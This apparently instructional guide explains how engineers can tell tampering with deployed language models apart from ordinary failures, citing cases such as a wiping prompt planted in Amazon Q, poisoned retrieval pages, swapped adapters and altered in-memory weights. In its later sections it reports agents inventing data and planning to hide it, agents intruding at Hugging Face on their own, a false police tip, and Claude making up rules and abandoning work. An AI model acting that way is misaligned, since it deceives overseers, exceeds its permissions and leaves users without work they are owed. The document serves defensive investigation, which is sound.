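### Tampering that users could not see

In July 2025 an attacker added code to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, without changing the model itself. The code would have started the assistant with permission to use all its tools. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* quotes the planted instruction, which told the assistant to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources.

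According to a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud company, AWS (2025), the attacker got in through a pull request, which anyone can submit to propose a change to an open-source project. A service called CodeBuild automatically built and ran the proposed code, which could read an access token from the build machine's memory. The token gave write access to the project's repository, so the attacker could add code without anyone's approval.

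According to the repository's public history, the malicious instruction dates from 13 July. Amazon released it in version 1.84.0 on 17 July and issued a clean version about 31 hours later. The attacker had set the build to fetch the instruction only for public releases, so a test build would not have contained it.

A syntax error stopped the malicious code in the Amazon Q Developer extension from running, so users had no odd behaviour to report. According to The Stack, AWS discovered the attack while assessing a report from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences about the weakness in CodeBuild. AWS confirmed the cause by inspecting the code. On 23 July it described the change as "attempted" and said it had not affected any users. Two days later it revised its bulletin, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), to say that it had distributed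 the malicious code with the extension. The first official account of an incident may therefore understate how widely a malicious change was distributed.

AWS advises CodeBuild customers to search their repository logs for unusual activity by the credentials they gave the service. In a case like Amazon Q, these logs are the first place to look, because the attacker's commits would appear there under an account that normally does only routine work.

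Even less is public about an earlier case at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August. The company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project (quoted in English by Futurism). Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, adds that the intern was on a team responsible for advertising technology.

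*The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes posts on Chinese social media claiming that the intern had injected code and altered parameters on a group of computers. According to rumours, the incident involved 8,000 processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

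In its statement, ByteDance did not explain what had looked wrong, who noticed or how long the interference lasted. The case is good evidence that an insider can interfere with model training, but it can't be used to teach engineers what such interference looks like. A team that suspects similar interference would need the version history of its training code and the logs of each training job. It could then repeat a suspect job with reviewed code and the same data, and compare the results. Small differences would be weak evidence of tampering, since training rarely produces exactly the same weights twice.

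### The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a site where many companies download their models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious data set made one of its processing machines run the attacker's code. The attacker then collected credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed its models had been involved.

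Hugging Face's automated monitoring uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts pointed to the intrusion. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, the same week it detected it. Its staff also used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The analysis took hours instead of the days they would normally have expected.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models or data sets. It also verified that its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. Behavioural testing could not have supported such a broad conclusion, because it cannot rule out tampering in even one model.

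Such conclusions depend on which records the investigators examined. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the attacker lacked the access to publish one. An intruder with enough access may also be able to edit the logs, which is a good reason to store them under separate credentials.

Investigators can also use logs to narrow an inquiry. After researchers demonstrated another weakness in CodeBuild, AWS (2026) reviewed its build and account activity logs and concluded that nobody else had exploited it.

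### A poisoned retrieval store

If an attacker poisons a document in a retrieval store, the resulting errors appear only when the system retrieves a false passage from that document. A typical retrieval system cuts documents into passages and represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers. It converts the customer's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds their text to the prompt.

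Suppose an intruder has inserted false bank details into the courier firm's help page on customs charges. An engineer reviews 1,000 answers about payments and finds that the system retrieved this page for 50 of them. Of those 50 answers, 46 contain the false details, and none of the other 950 do. The four correct answers among the 50 don't show that the page is safe, because a model sometimes ignores a retrieved passage or draws on a different one.

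The engineer can then repeat the 46 questions with the page removed, and again with its last approved version. If the false details disappear both times, the page caused the errors. But the answers would look the same whether someone tampered with the page or a member of staff pasted in the wrong account number by mistake. To tell which happened, the engineer needs the page's provenance, meaning where it came from, who has edited it and who approved each edit.

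Checking the original page may not reveal tampering, because search indexes often keep their own copy of each passage. An intruder who can write to the index can change that copy while the original page stays correct. Engineers therefore need to log the exact text that the system added to the prompt. Attackers can also write a passage that matches a wide range of questions, so that errors spread across many subjects and resemble those caused by a change to the system prompt.

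The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping external data on an isolated system until automated tests have checked it for malicious content. They add that methods for tracking every change to a data set since its creation are still in development. For now, a firm may have a full history for documents its own staff wrote and almost none for those it bought or copied from elsewhere.

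### A swapped model or adapter

Someone with access to the serving system can replace the approved model with a different one or add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without altering its main file. In a common design, a layer that used to compute Wx from its input x now computes Wx + BAx, where W is the original table of weights and A and B are two smaller tables supplied by the adapter.

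A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter that modifies it using two smaller matrices, one with eight rows and the other with eight columns, needs only 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. Adding such an adapter does not change the hash of the main model file, so a team that checks only the largest file can miss the change.

Users may notice a difference in style, such as longer answers, new formatting or an unfamiliar way of refusing requests. Token counts are a more precise sign. Models from different families often split the same text into different tokens. If a fixed test message has always used 212 tokens and now uses 198, the tokenizer, the prompt or the formatting around it has changed. An unchanged count does not rule out an added adapter, because adapters normally leave the tokenizer alone. Token probabilities may shift whether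 or not the count changes, and statistical tests can show whether the shift is larger than chance would explain.

A changed count may also come from the chat template, which arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the format a model expects. Many people download models as GGUF files, which contain both the template and the weights. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* investigated whether attackers could hide instructions in the template. Such instructions would apply every time the model ran, and an engineer who opened the operator's prompt file would not find them. In January 2026 Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, nearly all of which had templates.

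Engineers can settle most suspicions of this kind by checking deployment logs, provided the logs record every file a server loaded, when it loaded the file and which account ordered the change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to keep a registry of verified, tested and approved model versions. An engineer can compare the hashes of the model, adapter, tokenizer and template on a server with those in the registry.

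### How hashes and signatures work

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. It divides the file into blocks of 512 bits and starts from a fixed value h₀. For each block m_i it computes

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, m_i),

where f is a fixed mixing function. The last value is the hash, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. Because every step depends on the one before, changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. No one has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

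To check a download, the engineer computes its hash and compares it with the one the publisher lists. A mismatch means the files differ, but tampering may not be the cause, because an interrupted download or a conversion to another file format also changes the hash.

A match is only as trustworthy as the listed hash, because an attacker who can replace a model on a download page may also be able to replace the hash beside it. Publishers can guard against this by using a secret key to create a digital signature from the hash. Anyone can then use the matching public key to verify that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its NIM software packages so that customers can detect unauthorised changes before deploying the models.

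Checking a signature, like checking a hash, cannot detect poisoning that happened before signing, because the publisher signs whatever weights the training produced. Katie Paxton-Fear could have signed her backdoored coding model, and every intact copy would have passed the signature check.

The Amazon Q case had the same weakness. A user's copy of version 1.84.0 could match Amazon's release exactly and still contain the attacker's code. AWS published the hash of that version so that customers could recognise the copy they had to remove.

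To look for tampering that happened before the signature, a team needs earlier records, such as the origin of the training data and the history of the training code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also suggest reproducible builds, in which the developer supplies a model's components and instructions so that users can build it themselves and compare the result. This works well for ordinary software, but for a large language model it would mean repeating very expensive training, and the new weights would probably not match bit for bit.

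### Weights altered in memory

Hash checks normally cover the model file on disk, but the answers come from a copy in the server's memory. An attacker with enough access can alter that copy after the file has passed every check. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes a report by Eclypsium, a hardware security company, that calls the difference between the file and the copy an "integrity gap".

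Careless or random changes to a model's weights tend to do obvious damage. Many systems store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that uses eight bits for an exponent. The number 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110. Flipping the first of those bits makes the exponent 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. The model uses this number in its later calculations, and its answers can turn to nonsense on every subject. Flipping the last bit of the weight instead would change it only from 0.5 to about 0.504, which nobody would notice.

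A sudden, broad loss of accuracy on one server, while others running the same file remain normal, can be a sign that someone has altered the model's weights in memory. Faulty memory can also cause this. Reloading the weights should restore accuracy in either case, so a successful restart does little to identify the cause. To investigate, the engineer needs a hash of the weights in memory taken before the reload, the server's hardware error logs and a record of who had administrative access.

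A skilled attacker can be more selective. In October 2026 CNN's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* described a demonstration in which Eclypsium altered the weights of a running model on an Nvidia platform. The changes greatly raised the probability the model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on tampered hardware advised a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The researchers said the attack takes less than a minute and the user cannot detect it.

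The attacker generally needs network access to one of two components that help run or manage servers, and certain security settings must be off. Nvidia called the scenarios hypothetical and said that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium sells products that guard against such threats, so it has a commercial interest. However, Nvidia did not dispute that the method could work on an unprotected system. To an engineer, such a change would resemble a backdoor because its effect is narrow, and a prompt change because it starts suddenly. Engineers could detect it by sending the same questions to several servers if the attacker had altered only one.

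A backdoor can also be split between a model and the chip it runs on. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes an attack called HAMLOCK, which researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida built for models that classify images. They changed the weights of at most three neurons, the model's small computing units, so that a trigger in the image produced unusually high values. A hidden circuit in the chip detected those values, and a second circuit forced the model to choose the attacker's answer.

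In the simplest version of HAMLOCK, a model running on the malicious chip misclassified every image that contained the trigger. On other hardware, the same model misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of them, and two tools for finding backdoored models detected nothing. HAMLOCK has not been shown to work on language models, but it gives teams a reason to run some of their tests on the machines that serve customers, since a test on a developer's computer would have missed the attack.

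Some processors can help prove what they are running through a procedure called remote attestation. NVIDIA's verification service, for example, compares a signed report on the hardware and software with known-good values before the system receives any secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model. This check typically happens once, at startup, so it can't by itself detect later changes. It also relies on a signing key that the manufacturer builds into the chip, so a customer who doubts the manufacturer has little reason to trust the report.

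## Telling compromise apart from ordinary failures

Language models misbehave every day without being attacked, and several ordinary faults leave the same log entries as a backdoor or an edited prompt. An engineer who knows the mechanism behind each fault can usually test for it, which is quicker than trying to prove that nobody has tampered with the system.

### Hallucination, chance and changed traffic

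A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The model generates each token because it is a likely continuation, and nothing in the calculation checks whether the finished sentence is true. When the training text contains little about a subject, an invented name or number in the usual format can be more likely than "I don't know". The weights stay the same from one request to the next, so a model may repeat a false answer for weeks, and repetition alone doesn't show that someone planted it.

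A model with access to tools can send hallucinated claims to people outside the conversation. kikar.co.il's *בינה מלאכותית "מצאה" חשוד ברצח*, an Israeli news report, describes how Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July 2026. The model claimed to have seen a man matching a description near the scene, although the police web page contained no description of a suspect. In a tool log, this would look like an unrequested data transfer by a hijacked agent. The police said nobody had breached their systems, and the tip had gone to a spam folder. Anthropic discovered it only on 28 September.

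A model can also give odd answers by chance, because the serving system picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the courier firm's assistant has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being rude in any conversation and handles 20,000 conversations a day. It will be rude once a day on average, but on 8 per cent of days it will be rude three times or more, and three complaints in one afternoon can look like a new problem with the model.

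A system can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Each addition involves rounding, so the totals can differ slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the system picks, and every later token may then differ.

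A model's average behaviour can also shift because its users have changed. If the courier firm's assistant gives refunds in 2 per cent of domestic conversations and 6 per cent of international ones, and a tenth of conversations are international, the overall refund rate is 2.4 per cent. If an advertising campaign abroad then raises the international share to half, the overall rate rises to 4 per cent. Someone watching only that rate would see it increase by two-thirds, though the assistant treats each kind of customer as before.

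### Glitch tokens

In February 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that some of OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat certain tokens, now known as glitch tokens. When they asked a model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute". Other glitch tokens drew evasions or insults.

Several of these tokens were usernames from a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together. Developers build a tokenizer by finding strings that occur often in a sample of text, and the usernames evidently occurred often enough to become single tokens. The models probably gave odd replies because the text OpenAI then trained them on rarely or never contained the usernames. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which training adjusts when the token occurs. Without enough examples, the numbers stay close to their random starting values and carry no useful meaning.

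In a log, a glitch token looks much like a backdoor trigger, because in both cases one rare string makes the model's answers bizarre. An engineer can ask the model to repeat the string. It usually can't repeat a glitch token, but it may be able to repeat a trigger. Respelling the string so that the tokenizer splits it differently should also stop a glitch token's effect, but it would stop a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger as well. The best check is to test the string on a clean copy of the same model, because a glitch token will disturb that copy too.

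### Serving bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The company attributed them entirely to bugs in its own infrastructure, but their effects resembled several signs of tampering.

From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. Some customers therefore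 had repeated trouble while others had none, which could suggest a trigger tied to particular accounts.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. People who wrote in English could find a Thai greeting or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and programmers could find obvious syntax errors in the code they received. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

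The last bug was in the code that selects the next token. This code considers only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 0.99. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had found that it sometimes dropped the most probable one. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. For example, between 0.25 and 0.5 the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only values about 0.002 apart, so probabilities of 0.3005 and 0.3010 become the same number, while at 32 bits they remain different.

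The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which could return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently when debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the problem in the Haiku 3.5 model and found matching user reports for Opus 3. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

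Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the normal level of complaints. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. Privacy controls restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

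The TPU error and the token-selection bug did not affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and misrouting was much rarer there, peaking at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform. A customer with access to the same model through two suppliers could therefore have sent both the same prompts and compared the answers. If only one supplier's answers had contained stray Thai, the weights would have been an unlikely cause.

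A provider's status page is less helpful. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added another model to its list of those affected on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug began. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes bizarre answers in August 2026 to a technical glitch, and notes that xAI described its services as operational. "Operational" generally means that servers are returning answers, which may still be nonsense.

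### Updates by the provider

A provider's update can suddenly change how a model behaves. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

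Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.50. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.64, so the model can learn to flatter without anyone deliberately rewarding flattery.

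OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong. The company had not announced the update prominently because it expected the effects to be subtle.

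An engineer outside OpenAI would have seen a sudden, unexplained change across many unrelated conversations, much like the one caused by Grok's altered system prompt. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, then began a rollback to the old model on Monday that took about 24 hours. Answers collected over those few days could therefore have come from three different configurations, which made the record harder to interpret.

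Providers also change the software around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three separate changes:

| Period | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour; a bug cleared it at every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
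| 16 to 20 April | Added an instruction limiting the length of answers | Worse code; a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The second bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard for staff to reproduce; one hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic's API was unaffected throughout, so a developer who sent the same task directly to the model could have learned that the fault was in the product around it.

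Developers sometimes hide deliberate changes to a model's behaviour. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic wrote in the system card, its technical description of the model, that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Breunig, 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*). They could work by modifying the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, or adding numbers called steering vectors to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

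Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits on 10 June, after two days. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the company's estimate that they had affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Fortune (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called the policy "appalling". To a customer, a model that became less competent on one subject without notice would have looked backdoored, because only the provider knew that it had authorised the change.

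### Side effects of training

Training can produce a narrow, odd behaviour that nobody intended. *Where the goblins came from* is OpenAI's account of why its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. With GPT-5.4, investigators noticed that these mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot.

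OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives figures that would alarm anyone looking for a backdoor. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with the personality as without it [(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78].

The investigators compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the data sets they examined. The habit then spread beyond that personality. Some of the model's own answers went into later training data, which made the words more common. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to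 suppress the words.

The instruction also caused suspicion. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes it as beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls". An engineer who found that sentence in a prompt file might well think an intruder had written it, but the change history would show that OpenAI's own staff had added it.

### Harmful conduct learned in training

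Sometimes authorised training produces conduct that is dangerous as well as odd. Such conduct belongs in a separate category because the usual remedies for tampering don't work. Nobody has made an unauthorised change, so every intact copy of the model can behave the same way, and restoring a known-good copy doesn't fix the problem.

CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. News.at's *OpenAI machte weitere KI-Probleme öffentlich* reports that in one, a model could not find the data a user had asked for, invented them and at first intended to conceal this. OpenAI also found instructions that its software had left for itself. One recommended being free of the "roles and identities" that restrained other chatbots. OpenAI said the model's behaviour did not change afterwards, but an engineer who found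 that note in an agent's memory would probably suspect prompt injection.

OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face on their own initiative, so even behaviour that alarming did not mean that an outsider had altered the model.

Fine-tuning a model narrowly on insecure code can make it broadly hostile. This counts as an ordinary failure only if the company chose the data itself. Even if a team finds that nobody tampered with a model, it may still be unsafe to keep running.

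### Hostile input to an intact model

A jailbreak normally works on any clean copy of the same model, and an injected instruction stops working once the engineer removes the text containing it.

Agents that keep notes between sessions complicate this second test. An agent may read a hostile web page on Monday, save an instruction from it to memory and follow it on Thursday, when the page is no longer in its input. This looks like the effect of an edited system prompt, except that it appears only in sessions that load that memory. An investigator has to examine stored notes and summaries as well as the documents the system retrieved that day.

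### Six questions that separate the causes

Engineers can narrow the possibilities with six questions, most of which they can answer by experiment or from records.

1. Does the behaviour recur when someone repeats the exact request? A stable cause usually shows itself again, while a sampling accident usually doesn't.
2. Does it depend on a narrow condition, such as a phrase, a date or a group of users? Backdoors, glitch tokens and poisoned documents do. An altered system prompt or a model update tends to have broader effects.
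3. Did it begin with a release? If so, the difference between the old and new versions is the natural place to look.
4. Does it appear in the known-good copy? If it does, no change made after the team stored that copy is needed to explain it.
5. Does it follow the hardware or the document? The engineer can send the same request to another server, then remove the retrieved text.
6. Would it serve an attacker? Advice to install software or pay into a new account deserves quicker attention than a misplaced goblin.

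Checking whether a fault recurs can mislead engineers. A fault that does not recur may still be real. Anthropic's token-selection bug appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size, and a backdoor may fire in only a small share of runs. Even a fault that recurs every time is ambiguous, because a model can hallucinate the same answer consistently.

A failure that appears only under narrow conditions is weaker evidence of compromise than it seems, as the 78-fold difference in goblins shows. The conditions can also go unnoticed if nobody records them. Anthropic's misrouting will look random to someone who doesn't record which server handled each request. If they record only users' names, they may conclude that it targeted certain people.

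Companies release software so often that almost any fault will begin soon after a release, whether or not the release caused it. At a firm that deploys every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, no fault can begin more than three days after a deployment. The first complaint may also come weeks after the fault began. Most of the complaints at Anthropic followed the traffic change of 29 August, but the routing error behind many of them had begun 24 days earlier. A release with an innocent purpose can still carry an attacker's change, as with Amazon Q, and a backdoor triggered by a date can activate on a day with no release.

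A known-good copy can contain a backdoor from the publisher's training data, and an engineer who sees the same behaviour in both copies may wrongly dismiss a report of compromise. If the copy runs on a different machine with a different prompt, a serving bug will disappear and the difference will look like proof that someone altered the live model, so teams need to change one component at a time. Customers who use a model through an API usually have no copy to test, although some providers let them request an older version.

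Odd behaviour that occurs on only one server may come from faulty memory, altered weights or a software error that affects one kind of chip. Odd behaviour that occurs only when the model reads a certain document may still come from the model, because a harmless page could happen to contain a glitch token or the trigger for a backdoor in the weights. Removing the page would stop the odd answers whether the fault was in the page or the model. To find out which, the engineer can keep the suspicious phrase and replace the rest of the page, then give the original page to a different model.

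Asking whether a behaviour would serve an attacker is the least reliable way to identify compromise, though it is the most tempting. Almost any failure could benefit someone. Insecure code helps intruders, flattery helps a company that wants people to keep chatting, and a wrong delivery date helps a rival courier, but models that nobody has tampered with produce all three. A behaviour with no apparent use to an attacker may also have been planted, either by an attacker testing access or by a researcher. Researchers planted the gibberish that followed SUDO, for example.

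A plausible motive can strongly influence how people read a log, as a dispute in November 2026 shows. Users accused Claude of deliberately spoiling their projects, especially in machine learning. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a start-up founder who said the models tried to sabotage AI research at every step, and a Reddit user who thought Anthropic had programmed Claude not to build anything that might compete with the company. The suspicion had some basis, because Anthropic had hidden its limits on Fable 5 in June and had openly restricted Fable 5.2's abilities in certain areas of AI research.

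Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone. He attributed some complaints to excessive caution, in which a model working on a long task makes up rules for itself and follows them too strictly. He said the same thing happened in Anthropic's own work and with Opus 5.5, which lacked the latest training changes. Comparing a suspect model with a known-good copy is sensible, but in this case the comparison comes from the accused company.

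*Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* adds figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. On open-ended research problems, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63 per cent of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13 per cent of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4 per cent for Fable 5.1. Changes to the instructions and the surrounding software could reduce these early stops. Unfinished work was common enough to explain many complaints, but the figures can't show what happened in any one user's session.

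Some users also treated Claude's apologies as confessions, but Breunig objects that Claude almost always apologises after a bad session, even when its decision was right.

### One report with several possible causes

Suppose the courier firm has a second assistant, which helps developers connect their online shops to the firm's booking system. A customer writes that the assistant told them to install a software package called parcel-sync-helper, which nobody at the firm has heard of.

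The last question gives the same answer whatever the cause. Installing a package lets its author's code run on the customer's machine, which would suit an attacker very well. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it doesn't help to explain the recommendation. The other five questions do:

| Likely cause | Recurs? | Narrow condition | Began | In the known-good copy? | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
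| Hallucination | In some runs; others invent different names | Questions that the firm's documentation doesn't answer | No clear date | Yes | Neither server nor document |
| Provider's model update | In most runs | None beyond the subject | On the day of the update | No, if the copy uses the older model | The model version |
| Edited help page | In most runs that retrieve the page | Questions that bring up the page | When the index took in the edit | Only if it receives the same page | The document |
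| Serving bug | Now and then | None that anyone can see | After a deployment | No, if it runs on other servers | One group of servers |
| Backdoor from fine-tuning | In nearly every run with the trigger | Customers who name a certain shop platform | When the fine-tuned model went live | Only if the team stored the copy after fine-tuning | The platform's name |

If the answers fit the first row, the engineer should look up the package in the public registry. If it doesn't exist, the model invented a plausible name. If it does exist, the engineer should check when it was created, because someone may have noticed that models tend to invent this name, registered it and filled it with malicious code. Customers who followed the assistant's advice would then be in danger even though its weights, prompt and documents were intact.

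The second row can have a harmless explanation. The newer model may have learned about a useful package that came out after its predecessor's training ended. In that case, the fact that the engineer hasn't heard of the package isn't evidence against it, and the firm can read the code and decide whether to approve it.

If someone has edited a help page to add a package, investigators can check the page's edit history. A partner company may have added the package with permission, an employee may have pasted in a suggestion from a forum, or an intruder may have used a stolen password. The approval record and a conversation with the account's owner can show which of these happened.

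In the fourth row, the correct package might be called parcel-sync-client. If a serving bug drops the most probable token after "parcel-sync-", the model continues with the next most probable one and produces a name that doesn't exist. The same bug would probably damage other words in answers from those servers. If their only mistake is to recommend one wrong package, perfectly spelled, a bug is less likely, and somebody should check which adapters the servers have loaded.

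For the final row, the engineer checks the fine-tuning data. Suppose that parcel-sync-helper is recommended in 60 of 3,000 transcripts, always to customers who name the same shop platform, and that one support agent wrote all 60. The agent may have recommended the package because it worked well for those customers, or may own it. The engineer's next step is to find out who published it.

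## Building a baseline and testing for change

To tell an attack from an accident, engineers often need to compare a model's present behaviour with its past behaviour. They can do this only if somebody recorded the past behaviour before anything went wrong. This record is called a baseline. A team builds one by sending the system canary prompts, which are fixed test prompts repeated on a schedule, and storing the answers along with measurements of them.

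### Choosing canary prompts

A useful set covers the different ways in which behaviour can change. The courier firm might write 200 prompts of these kinds:

| Kind of prompt | Example | What a different result may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | What is the number of the customs helpline? | An edited document or altered output |
| Many reasonable answers | Describe a delivery van in an unusual way | Answers that have become too similar |
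| Should be refused | Give me my neighbour's delivery address | Weaker restrictions |
| Harmless, but close to a forbidden request | Which address do you have for me? | Excessive refusals |
| Needs a tool | Where is test parcel 0001? | Extra, missing or redirected tool calls |
| Compares named firms | Which of these two insurers is better? (in both orders) | A new bias |

The tracking system has to return the same data for the test parcel every time, or the model's answers will change when the data does. But some canary prompts should carry the real date, because if the team fixes the date in all of them, a backdoor that activates in a certain year will never appear in the tests.

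The team should also keep its list of monitoring queries private. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues warn in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that a provider could recognise monitoring queries and give consistent answers only to those. An intruder who found the list could do the same.

### Fixing the settings and recording the measures

The team should store each answer with the model version, system prompt, tool definitions, temperature, maximum length and server that produced it. It should send every canary prompt many times, both at temperature zero and at the temperature used for customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that tests at temperature zero check only the most probable tokens, so they can miss a shift in probabilities that changes what many customers see.

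Four measures cover much of what can go wrong, and each has a trap:

- **Refusal rate** is the share of answers in which the model declines the request. Teams often use a second language model to classify the answers. An update to that second model can shift the refusal rate while the assistant behaves as before, so the team should fix its version and keep the original answers for rescoring.
- **Answer length** can keep the same average while some answers shrink and others grow. The median and the longest 5 per cent are worth recording too. A count in characters will still be comparable if the tokenizer changes.
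- **Output entropy** requires token probabilities, which many providers don't return. A team without them can count how many different answers it gets from 50 repeats of an open question.
- **Tool-call frequency** needs a separate count for each tool. A total would hide a conversation in which the assistant made one fewer parcel lookup and one more address lookup.

Because the mix of canary prompts is fixed, an advertising campaign abroad can't shift these measures the way it would shift the figures for real customers. But 200 prompts cover only a small part of what customers ask, so the team should also take the same measurements on a sample of real conversations.

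### Recording a new baseline after each authorised change

Before an authorised release, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same canary prompts on the same day. Someone reviews the differences, and the team stores the new baseline with the approval record. The team also keeps the old baseline in case a complaint arrives weeks later.

A team should not record a new baseline just to silence an unexplained alarm, because the effects of a possible compromise would then be treated as normal. A baseline that updates every week has a similar weakness. If the refusal rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a week, no weekly comparison will look unusual, but after a year the rate will be about five points lower. Keeping one fixed baseline for each approved version avoids this.

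### Why identical prompts give different answers

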